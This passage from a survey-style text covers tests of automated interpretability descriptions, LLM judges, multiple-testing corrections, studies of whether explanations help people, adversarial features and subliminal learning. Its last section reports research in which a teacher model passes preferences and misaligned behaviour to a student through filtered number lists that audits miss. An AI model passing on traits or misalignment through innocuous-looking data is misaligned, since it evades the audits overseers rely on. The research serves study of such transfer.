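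Puri and colleagues call the last measure "faithfulness", although it covers only the effect of altering the feature. Clarity and responsiveness both use

G = |2P − 1|

where P is the probability that a random text with the concept activates the feature more than a random text without it. If the concept makes no difference, P is 0.5 and G is 0. If every text with the concept has a higher activation, both are 1.

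The steering effect is

(R_max − R_0) / (1 − R_0)

R_0 is the share of the model's texts that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any of the strengths tried. If the share rises from 5% to 24%, the effect is (0.24 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 0.20.

For each kind of feature in the table below, the researchers examined 1,000 examples from one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

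| Type of feature | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The autoencoder's features score lower on clarity partly because some descriptions are close but not exact. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Texts written about belts didn't activate it, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the real texts that activated it contained the word.

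Altering neurons hardly ever produced the described concept. The score is the best result across several strengths of alteration, so luck can push it slightly above zero, and 0.01 is practically no effect. However, the explainer wrote these descriptions from inputs, and what activates a feature often differs in meaning from its effect on the output. In another comparison, descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes had a higher steering effect (0.29 versus 0.21) but lower clarity (0.38 versus 0.57). The measure also does not capture features that suppress a concept or check whether the altered text still makes sense.

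Puri and colleagues also re-examined simulation scores, using existing descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. This agrees with the result for GPT-2 XL, although the model is newer and the measures are different.

### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

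A high score would mean less if a network with random weights could get one too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with randomized weights. As a control, they also used trained models but replaced each occurrence of a word with new random numbers, so the models could not recognize it.

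For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features. It was then given texts with certain words marked and used only the description to judge whether those words activated the feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably higher than the randomized one.

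A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it processes the same word in roughly the same way each time. If an autoencoder picks out the direction for "refund", then "the word 'refund'" describes that feature accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features in the randomized networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The high scores may therefore have been correct, but they were not evidence that training had taught the network anything. Researchers who want to describe learned patterns should run the same procedure on a randomized copy of the network and compare the results.

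Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead. They kept some of its parts at or near random values and trained the rest. Descriptions of the resulting features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test that edits the model's behaviour through the features, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72, so this test didn't distinguish the two either.

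These baselines are only partly random, because the parts that weren't fixed could still learn. One version let each direction change as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with another one that training has found. Still, the results show that an autoencoder can score well even when training isn't free to choose every part of it.

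Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and tested four kinds of autoencoder on it. All four reproduced 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. So the concern that a rare pattern may never get its own feature is well founded, at least for artificial data.

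A low score is also ambiguous. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026), Paulo and Belrose point out that the usual score depends on the quality of the description and the judge as well as on how interpretable the feature is. A feature with a low score may therefore have a simple meaning that the explainer missed.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Most of these tests use a language model as a judge of whether a description fits a text. When a pattern is rare, even a good judge can make an accurate description look imprecise. Suppose a description fits exactly the 100 texts out of 1,000 on which the feature is active, and the judge is right about 95% of the active texts and 95% of the inactive ones. It accepts 95 of the 100 active texts but also 45 of the 900 inactive ones. Only 95 of the 140 accepted texts are active, so the measured precision is 0.68, although the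 description's true precision is 1.

Language models can be unreliable judges of whether a text contains a concept. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it. For partial matches, agreement was only 45%. These figures measure agreement between two models, and both could be wrong about the same text.

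Some of a judge's errors are predictable. Language models process tokens rather than individual letters, so they can misjudge descriptions about spelling, which Huang and colleagues checked with a program instead. A judge may also reject a true description because it sounds wrong, as Explingo's Grader may have done with the odourless mushrooms. People can label a sample of the texts that the judge accepted and a sample of those it rejected to estimate how often it wrongly accepts or rejects a text.

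A model that judges its own descriptions can miss its own misunderstandings. If it uses "legal language" to mean any formal writing, it will write a bad description, then read the phrase the same way when judging and approve it. Liu and colleagues checked for this bias in their agent DAFI, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for both writing and judging. They gave the same evidence to GPT-5.6 Sol, which agreed with 87.1% of the original decisions on whether a description of outputs passed and 80.4% of those on how a feature's inputs and outputs were connected. Two researchers also rated the connections for 40 features without seeing the scores, and agreed with the system's decisions in 95.0% and 92.5% of cases. This is reassuring, though 40 is a small sample.

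Tuning an explainer to a particular test also gives it an advantage on that test. The explainer behind the existing Llama descriptions was trained on descriptions with the best simulation scores. Puri and colleagues' method described the same neurons with slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. However, they had used FADE to refine their prompts, so their method had a similar advantage on FADE's measures. A test is most convincing when it wasn't used to produce the description.

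### Leaving out the near misses

Testing a description on random inactive texts can hide that it is too broad. Few random texts contain the word "stop", so a judge who has only the description "the word 'stop'" will rarely be wrong about them. To expose the mistake, the test needs inactive texts that contain the word, such as "the bus stop" and "please stop". EleutherAI acknowledges that random examples are weak evidence of precision and suggests looking for harder ones among texts that activate similar features.

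To test a description, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods, which tend to produce descriptions that are too broad and to miss that a feature may have several meanings. They also propose writing a description as separate components and refining it step by step. Separate components let a tester find which part is wrong instead of rejecting the whole description.

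DAFI's score for inputs builds near misses into the test. A language model writes some texts that should activate the feature and others that are close in meaning but should not. The score is

2 × A × B / (A + B)

where A is the share of the first group that activates the feature and B is the share of the second group that does not. If nine of ten matching texts activate it but only five of ten near misses leave it inactive, the score is 0.64. The ordinary average would be 0.70, so the formula penalizes a description that does well on only one side. The near misses themselves need checking, because language models are not good at writing texts that almost contain a concept, as EleutherAI notes.

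### Chance findings among many candidates

An explainer can propose hundreds of descriptions, and some will pass a statistical test by luck. A worthless description has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so if a researcher tests 200 worthless descriptions, about 10 will pass.

Suppose that 20 of the 200 descriptions are true and that the test accepts 80% of the true ones. On average, it will accept 16 true descriptions and 9 of the 180 false ones. About 36% of the accepted descriptions would then be false, even though each passed at the 5% level.

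The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 descriptions, each has to pass at 0.05/200, or 0.00025. This keeps the chance of accepting even one worthless description below 5%, but it also rejects many true ones.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the description is worthless. They then find the largest k for which

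p_(k) ≤ (k/200) × 0.05

and accept the first k descriptions. Suppose that the six smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0007, 0.0011, 0.0012 and 0.009, and that the rest are too large to pass. The limits for the first six are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001, 0.00125 and 0.0015. The fifth value is below its limit, so the procedure accepts the first five, including the fourth, which misses its own limit. Bonferroni would accept only the first.

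The standard guarantee for this procedure assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Descriptions of similar features can overlap in complicated ways, so their tests may not meet this assumption. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a version that works however the tests are related. This version tests whether removing a feature changes the model's output, and researchers can stop collecting data at any point without raising the error rate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that vary together as the real ones do but have no connection of their own to the outcome. A real feature counts as a finding only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

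A correction for multiple testing works only if it counts every version tested, including the discarded ones. If an agent tries ten versions of each of 200 descriptions and keeps the best version of each, the count is 2,000. It is simpler to choose the final versions first and then test only those on new data.

### A checklist for published descriptions

- Is the description about the data, the explained model or the world, and did the test use the true labels or the model's own outputs?
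- Is the wording precise enough for two people to agree on which texts it fits?
- Did the test use held-out data?
- Do the researchers report both precision and recall, and how common the pattern was in the test?
- Did the inactive examples include near misses?
- How well did a random description, or the same procedure on a randomized model, score?
- Did anyone change the described property or the feature itself and measure the effect?
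- Did a different model from the explainer do the judging, and did people check a sample?
- How many descriptions did the researchers try, and did they correct for that number?

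## Testing whether the explanation helps people

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the reader. A model predicted that a house near Paris would use 175 kilowatt-hours of electricity in one week of November 2009. GPT-4o received the forecast, its SHAP values and the model's average errors, and explained the forecast for a layperson. It correctly reported that the time of year had raised the forecast and that consumption in two earlier weeks had lowered it. It then advised the reader to trust the forecast to within 25 kilowatt-hours. The house used 208 kilowatt-hours, 33 more than forecast and outside that margin.

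The figure of 25 came from the model's root-mean-square error, which is a typical error size, not an upper limit. If errors follow a bell curve, about a third are larger. The explanation was faithful to the SHAP values, but a reader would mainly want to know whether to rely on this forecast, and SHAP values can't show that. Descriptions can also fail because they repeat what readers already know, or because readers infer something the text doesn't state.

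The example comes from Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, who tested whether fluent explanations lead to better decisions.

### Four abilities to test

To measure usefulness, a researcher compares readers who have the description with readers who have everything except the description. The comparison can test several abilities:

| Ability | Example for the pneumonia model |
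|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Will the model rate this patient as low risk? |
| Predicting the response to a change | What happens to the predicted risk if the entry for asthma changes from "no" to "yes"? |
| Applying what one has learned to new cases | After reading descriptions for some patients, can a doctor predict the model's output for others without one? |
| Knowing when to distrust the model | Should a doctor rely on the low predicted risk for this patient? |

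Researchers call the first two abilities *simulatability*. A doctor could have both and still make a dangerous decision. For example, a doctor who knows that the model lowers its estimate for patients with asthma can predict its output correctly, then send an asthma patient home because the output is low.

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in a study with 69 participants, warn that the traditional way of scoring people's predictions of an AI system's behaviour can give misleading results. The last ability in the table needs two scores instead of a single accuracy figure: how often readers accept the model's correct predictions, and how often they reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong prediction is called *overreliance*.

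### Five tasks with energy forecasts

Lukassen and colleagues added up the electricity readings from the house near Paris by week. They trained a tree-based model on 140 weeks to forecast the next week's consumption from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays, then tested it on the following 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained every forecast in at most six bullet points and 200 words. In an earlier study by the same group, texts by these two models had received average quality ratings of 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5.

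No people took part in the tests. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also acted as the readers, and were told to answer as someone with a limited background in machine learning and statistics. They made 2,730 judgements in five experiments. In all but the fourth experiment, they saw the forecast and its inputs with or without an explanation. In the fourth, only the examples could include prose. The table compares their accuracy when they also had the SHAP values and the model's average errors.

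| Task | Without prose | With prose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. The same task, with a placebo group added | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3. Predict how the forecast changes when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5a. Recognize a forecast from ordinary inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
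| 5b. Recognize a forecast from distorted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four tasks was statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed a real effect. For the first task, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly half the odds of a correct answer to one and a half times the odds, so the prose could have done a fair amount of harm or good.

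Lukassen and colleagues present the first task as a test of whether a reader can simulate the model, but the readers already had the forecast and were estimating its error. They chose from four ranges: below 5%, 5% to 15%, 15% to 30%, and 30% or more. The 5% to 15% range was correct for 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose it would have scored 48%, better than the language models did in either version of the task. The prompt may partly explain the low scores, because it warned against defaulting to a "safe" middle answer. But the scores also suggest that the available information gave little indication of how large an error would be, in which case even an excellent explanation could hardly have helped.

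The first two experiments are another reason for caution. They used the same task, explanations and readers, but accuracy with prose was 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other. This 8.7-point gap is larger than any difference the researchers measured between accuracy with and without prose in the first four tasks.

The third task is a better test of simulatability. The researchers changed the three most influential inputs, for example by raising or lowering an earlier week's consumption by 25%, and asked whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5%. The readers did better than chance, but the prose added little. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the SHAP values already contain most of the directional information this task requires, and that the prose mostly paraphrases them.

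In the fourth task, the readers studied five earlier weeks and their true outcomes, with or without explanations, then judged a new week that had no explanation. Accuracy was four percentage points higher with the explanations, a difference that could easily be chance. Each set of five examples also shared four with the next set, so the 55 tests provided less independent evidence than 55 tests with separate examples would have.

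### Placebo explanations

Text can make people more confident or cooperative even when it contains no useful reason. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to cut in at a photocopier. When the favour was small, people agreed about as often for an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", as for a real one. Researchers call such explanations *placebic*. Lukassen and colleagues cite more recent work by Joe Shymanski and colleagues, in which people found placebic explanations of AI systems as satisfying as ones they could act on.

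In the second experiment, some readers received a placebo, which was an explanation written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.8% with the placebo, 47.9% with the real explanation and 45.0% with neither. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.90 with the placebo, 3.95 with the real explanation and 3.81 with neither. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, regardless of its content.

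The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Only the difference between the real explanation and no explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The difference between the placebo and no explanation fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.051). The placebo also didn't differ significantly from the real explanation, but the result is too uncertain to show that the two have the same effect.

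The placebo, an explanation written for another week, also contained relevant information. The explainer received the same average errors for every week and had to include advice on how much confidence to place in the forecast. That advice matters most for estimating an error, and it could be much the same in the placebo as in the real explanation. A stricter placebo would leave it out.

In the first experiment, most of the rise in readers' confidence came from the numbers. Average confidence was 3.33 among readers who had only the forecast and its inputs, 3.81 with SHAP values and average errors added, and 3.92 with prose added as well. The increase from adding prose was not statistically significant (p = 0.62). Readers' confidence in their wrong answers also rose, from 3.46 with the least information to 3.90 with all of it, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prose from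 that of the numbers.

### Explanations of unusual inputs

The clearest result is about whether readers can tell when to distrust a forecast. Lukassen and colleagues made a distorted copy of each of the 60 weeks, setting the previous weeks' consumption far too low in the colder months and far too high in the warmer months. They then reran the model, recalculated the SHAP values and had the explainers write new texts. The readers had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

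The readers recognized only 15% of the distorted weeks with the prose, compared with 30% without it. They were slightly better at recognizing ordinary weeks, so the prose apparently made them more inclined to answer "reliable". Such a shift can look like an improvement when unusual inputs are rare. If 5% of weeks were distorted, overall accuracy would rise from 91.8% to 94.1% with the prose, even though the readers would miss more of the bad forecasts.

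The new explanations could be faithful to the SHAP values because the model computed its forecasts from the distorted inputs. They could also cite the model's average errors, but those came from ordinary weeks. The explainer's instructions didn't tell it to check whether the inputs were normal, and Lukassen and colleagues leave open whether a broader prompt would have prevented the problem.

A simple program could have caught all 60 distorted copies by checking whether the most recent week's consumption fell within the range the researchers had recorded. In every copy, it was at least 10% below the lowest recorded value or at least 10% above the highest. Lukassen and colleagues recommend warning readers about such values separately, preferably before the explanation, because fluent prose could otherwise hide the problem.

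### Would people respond in the same way?

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are poor substitutes for a layperson in one important respect, because they can read a table of SHAP values. Prose that tells them nothing new may still help someone who can't understand the table. In the study of XAIstories, people predicted the effect of changing two features better with stories than with SHAP plots. Lukassen and colleagues think people may do worse than their language models, since fluent text tends to sway people more easily. Both effects are plausible, and only an experiment with people can show which is larger. Newer language models might also respond differently.

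Explanations in plain words may not help people, since other kinds of explanation have failed to in some studies. Lukassen and colleagues cite two such studies. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's wrong recommendations but did not improve the joint performance of person and system. Sérgio Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people with SHAP or LIME explanations were less accurate than people with the raw data alone.

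*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found that feature-based explanations did not improve people's decisions and increased their overreliance on the AI system. Example-based explanations reduced overreliance, and people who had them did better than either people or the AI system alone.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had participants think aloud. Participants overrode a prediction they believed was wrong because they had a strong view of the right answer, saw evidence in the explanation that discredited the prediction, or drew on what they thought AI systems do badly.

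This is a problem for unintuitive patterns, because a reader's intuition about the feature is likely to be wrong or missing. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) hypothesizes that people who lack the intuition to judge a prediction are more likely to agree with the model, and that people who have an intuition agree more often when the explanation matches it. If both hypotheses are right, novices could accept an odd but correct description too easily, while people with firm opinions could reject it too easily.

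People can also invent a reason where none exists, as they did for the randomly highlighted words in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues. A participant may therefore say that a description makes sense only because they have invented a reason for it. Asking participants to apply the description to new cases is a better test.

### When descriptions did help

The main evidence that plain-language descriptions help with unintuitive patterns comes from the 2025 study of hotel reviews. In a human evaluation, Qu and colleagues found that the descriptions helped people better understand the cues in deceptive reviews.

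The study differed from the one on energy forecasts in two ways that probably matter. First, its descriptions gave readers new information. "Deceptive reviews use prominent place names" contains information that a highlighted "Chicago" does not, whereas a sentence about a SHAP value restates a number the reader already has. Second, the descriptions were meant for people without access to a classifier, who have no prediction to accept or reject, so a fluent explanation can't increase their reliance on one.

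The content of the descriptions also mattered, at least for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose accuracy fell when it received descriptions based on general knowledge. Those descriptions were plausible too, so they served as a kind of placebo. A study that gave some people the placebo descriptions and others the descriptions based on the predictive words would show whether the content helps people too.

When readers can see the classifier's answer, it may help to also show them a *dissenting explanation*, which argues for a different answer. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested this on fake hotel reviews. If the classifier calls a review fake, for example, the dissenting explanation might point to details about the room that suggest the reviewer really stayed there. Participants who saw dissenting explanations relied less on the model when it was wrong, and their accuracy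 did not fall.

When a pattern is unintuitive, the dissenting text has to be as well founded as the original. A language model can argue fluently for either label, and readers who can't check the arguments may choose the one they like better.

### Reading a correlation as a cause

Readers may also take a description as advice. The sentence "if the applicant had earned more, the model would have approved the loan" is about the model, but people often use sentences like this to talk about causes. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested whether such statements change what people believe about the world.

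In one experiment, 93 people were asked to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group received no information about an AI system. Another learned that a system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. The last group received the same prediction and an explanation for each of nine factors. According to one explanation, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

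The factors ranged from likely causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree, to likely results of one, such as renting a penthouse. For each factor, participants rated two things from 0 to 100:

- whether they would expect employees with that factor to earn more
- whether they would recommend that Tom adopt it in the hope of earning more

The first question is about correlation and the second is about cause, so someone could reasonably expect people in penthouses to earn more without advising Tom to rent one.

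Participants who received the explanations were significantly more willing to recommend action than either of the other groups. But they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than did participants who were given only the prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have changed beliefs about causes but not about correlations. Recommendations did not differ significantly between groups for education or for working in the public or private sector, which most participants already regarded as causes.

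The effect was fairly small, so Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people. Half were told in a note that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor linked to a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause it. For people who saw explanations, the note added that these also described correlations. The explanations again made people who didn't get the note more willing to recommend action. People who got both the explanations and the note didn't make significantly different recommendations from people who had only the prediction.

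This is encouraging, but the study made the warning easy to remember. Participants saw it on a separate page and were reminded of it before the questions, whereas a warning in a product's documentation would be easier to forget. The warning was also the same for office plants as for university degrees, although a degree probably does raise many people's salaries. A separate warning for each pattern would be more informative, provided that there is evidence about what causes the pattern.

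The explanations in these experiments followed a fixed template. An explainer that adds a causal reason of its own, such as "people with office plants are more productive", might mislead readers more, though Tešić and Hahn did not test this.

Explanations may also mislead professionals. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2023) concerns counsellors at a public employment service who used a model to predict which jobseekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. It argues that an explanation can draw a counsellor's attention to a feature that conflicts with their beliefs and away from other relevant features. The counsellor may then give that feature too much causal importance.

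### What a description should state

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, observe that users draw wrong conclusions about things an explanation leaves unstated. They propose pairing explanations so that one supplies what another lacks. A single description can also prevent some of these errors by stating its scope, strength and exceptions, and whether it claims a cause.

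"The model predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma" is faithful to the pneumonia model but has none of these. Using the made-up weight of −0.5 from the earlier example, a fuller version might be:

> In records from 78 American hospitals, the model predicts a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. For an otherwise average patient, asthma lowers the prediction from about 10% to about 6%. Doctors think faster and more intensive treatment explains this pattern, which does not show that asthma itself protects patients. The records cover only patients treated in hospital, so the prediction is unsuitable for deciding whom to send home.

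The *scope* specifies which data and model the description is about. It matters because the same word can indicate opposite things in different collections, as "minutes" does in reviews of car products and pet products.

The *strength* should be a number that readers can use. Suppose again that 60% of fake reviews and 40% of genuine ones name the city. In a collection where half the reviews are fake, 60% of the reviews that name the city are fake. On a website where one review in ten is fake, the share is

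(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.14

A reader who learns only that fake reviews tend to name the city might reject every review that does, although about six in seven of those would be genuine. The description should therefore give the percentages of fake and genuine reviews that name the city, and state how common fakes were in the data.

*Exceptions* are cases where the reader should not rely on the pattern. Some are known in advance, such as patients treated at home, and the explainer can include them in the description. Others depend on the individual case, such as a week with abnormally low electricity consumption. A program must check for these each time, because the explainer can't include them in a description written beforehand.

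The statement about *cause* should separate what researchers have tested from what they suspect. The last sentence of the asthma description gives the reason as the doctors' opinion. If an explainer had suggested the reason and nobody had checked it, the description would need to present it as a hypothesis or leave it out.

All this makes a description longer, and Tešić and Hahn note that more complex explanations may take more time to read and be less satisfying. None of these experiments tested a description with all four parts. A researcher could compare such a description with the short version on the four abilities, and include a placebo of the same length to check whether any benefit comes from the added information.

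## Patterns that plain language may not capture

Stating a pattern's scope, strength and exceptions makes a description more accurate but also longer. Some patterns could have so many exceptions that a description listing them all would be too long to use. There may be nothing to list for other patterns, because people can't perceive what the model responds to.

### Each exception costs words

Suppose a model reads whole product reviews and responds to the word "minutes". A researcher has 1,000 reviews containing the word and counts how often each description of this pattern correctly predicts whether the word pushes the model toward "positive" or "negative". The numbers here are made up.

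| Description | Total words | Reviews predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "Minutes" is a sign of a positive review | 8 | 700 |
| … except for pet products | 12 | 820 |
| … and after "within" | 15 | 880 |
| … unless the product is glue | 20 | 890 |
| … and 37 more exceptions | about 200 | 1,000 |

The exception for pet products corrects 30 reviews per word, the one for glue corrects 2, and the last 37 correct less than one each. The full list is always right, but it is no longer an explanation, because a reader can't remember 40 exceptions or use them to work out what the model will do with a product that isn't on the list.

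An idea that connects the exceptions can shorten a list of them. "'Minutes' is positive for how long a job took and negative for how long a product lasted" has 17 words and might be right about 960 reviews. It can be this short because readers already distinguish how long a job takes from how long a product lasts. When an explainer produces a long list of exceptions, the pattern may be irregular, the explainer may have missed the idea that connects them, or people may have no such idea.

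GPT-6 Astra's formulas for Liu and Yang's stroke models show the same trade-off in practice. They approximated the models closely, but most were too long to read.

### Image features that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an input, such as a photograph, that has been changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these errors come from real patterns in the data that classifiers use but people can't perceive. Researchers had tended to treat the errors as aberrations.

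They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

This means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is *robust* if it remains useful after the most damaging small change δ to each image:

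E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ above zero

A useful feature that fails this second condition is *non-robust*. For example, a faint texture might be a non-robust sign of a cat, because tiny changes to many pixels could reverse it. Pointed ears would be a robust sign, because no invisible change can remove them.

To test whether such features can support a classifier on their own, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled:

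1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the picture "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with part of ImageNet. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy.

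| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking, although its scores are the lowest. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from visible shapes will call new dogs cats and almost always be wrong. The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, so it had learned something else that connects pictures with their true classes. With random labels, some visible information can leak into the training set, and Gabriel Goh showed that a classifier can gain a little accuracy from it. Fixed labels avoid this problem because they make visible information point to the wrong class.

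An explainer given the training set with fixed labels would probably write "pictures of dogs are labelled 'cat'". This is true of every dog in the set, but it would often mispredict how the classifier labels a new photograph.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They suggest changing how models are trained. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a classifier that resists small changes to its input. An ordinary classifier trained on these pictures was much harder to fool. But preventing a model from using non-robust features can make it less accurate.

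Later work disputes how much this theory explains. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit useful features, and a classifier trained on them does not learn to recognize ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose representations from them alone.

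Neither objection explains away the 43.7%. A classifier can evidently learn patterns that people can't see, even if those patterns don't cause every adversarial example and are of little use for other tasks. But people may still be able to describe such patterns with the help of an instrument, as a botanist can describe a flower's ultraviolet markings after an ultraviolet camera reveals them. The experiment doesn't rule out a similar instrument for revealing the patterns that image classifiers learn.

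### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They call this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original design:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
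2. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Train a "student", which is another copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers without this training and in up to 50.4% with it. Cloud and colleagues also found that a teacher can pass on misaligned behaviour, so the effect isn't limited to harmless preferences.

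The effect depends on details of the training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

W₀ is an original weight matrix, A and B are the trainable matrices, and α sets the size of the correction. The rank r limits how complex the correction can be. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and fell to 22.0% at rank 256. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Subliminal learning disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights directly, and mostly disappeared when the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing.

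*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) traces many of the failures to the way the student learns rather than to the data. Two Llama models showed little effect with the usual training, but they picked up the preferences when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt or trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. The second method doesn't use LoRA, so subliminal learning is not purely a LoRA artifact. Teacher and student usually have to come from the same model, although recent work has found transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broader range of questions.

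An explainer that reads the number lists will miss the teacher's preference for an animal. Hu and colleagues showed GPT-5.4-mini examples from the data and asked it to propose system prompts that could have produced them, giving it the score of each earlier proposal. It did not name the animal in any of 20 runs. One proposal for the data from a teacher model that preferred cats began "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver."

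Their own method, SALVE, named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It relies on the fact that the teacher's real prompt should predict the data better than any other. If s* is the real prompt and s is a candidate, the average prediction error is

L(s) = constant + E_x[ D_KL( p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s) ) ]

where p(y | x, s) is the probability of answer y to question x under prompt s. D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero only when they match. SALVE first replaces the prompt with adjustable numbers and trains them to predict the data. It then asks the same model to write out its system prompt and builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that predict the data best. For the cat data, it produced a prompt about an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

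The data therefore had a short, plain description that the explainer could not find by reading the data. That description, "a model that loves cats wrote these numbers", tells us where the numbers came from but not what is unusual about them. Someone who knows it can predict what a student model may learn, but still can't tell which of two lists came from the cat-loving teacher.

The numbers may not follow any meaningful rule. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights of teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They take this as a sign that the effect depends on structure in the weights that is unrelated to meaning, and add that a standard audit of the data would not catch the transfer.

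SALVE did much worse when Hu and colleagues created the teacher's preference by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt. In about a third of these runs, SALVE's candidates included a text that named the animal, but SALVE selected a different one, which suggests that more generic texts sometimes predicted the numbers better. Hu and colleagues suspect that a prompt can't fully reproduce the effect of a change inside the model.

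### The pull of familiar ideas

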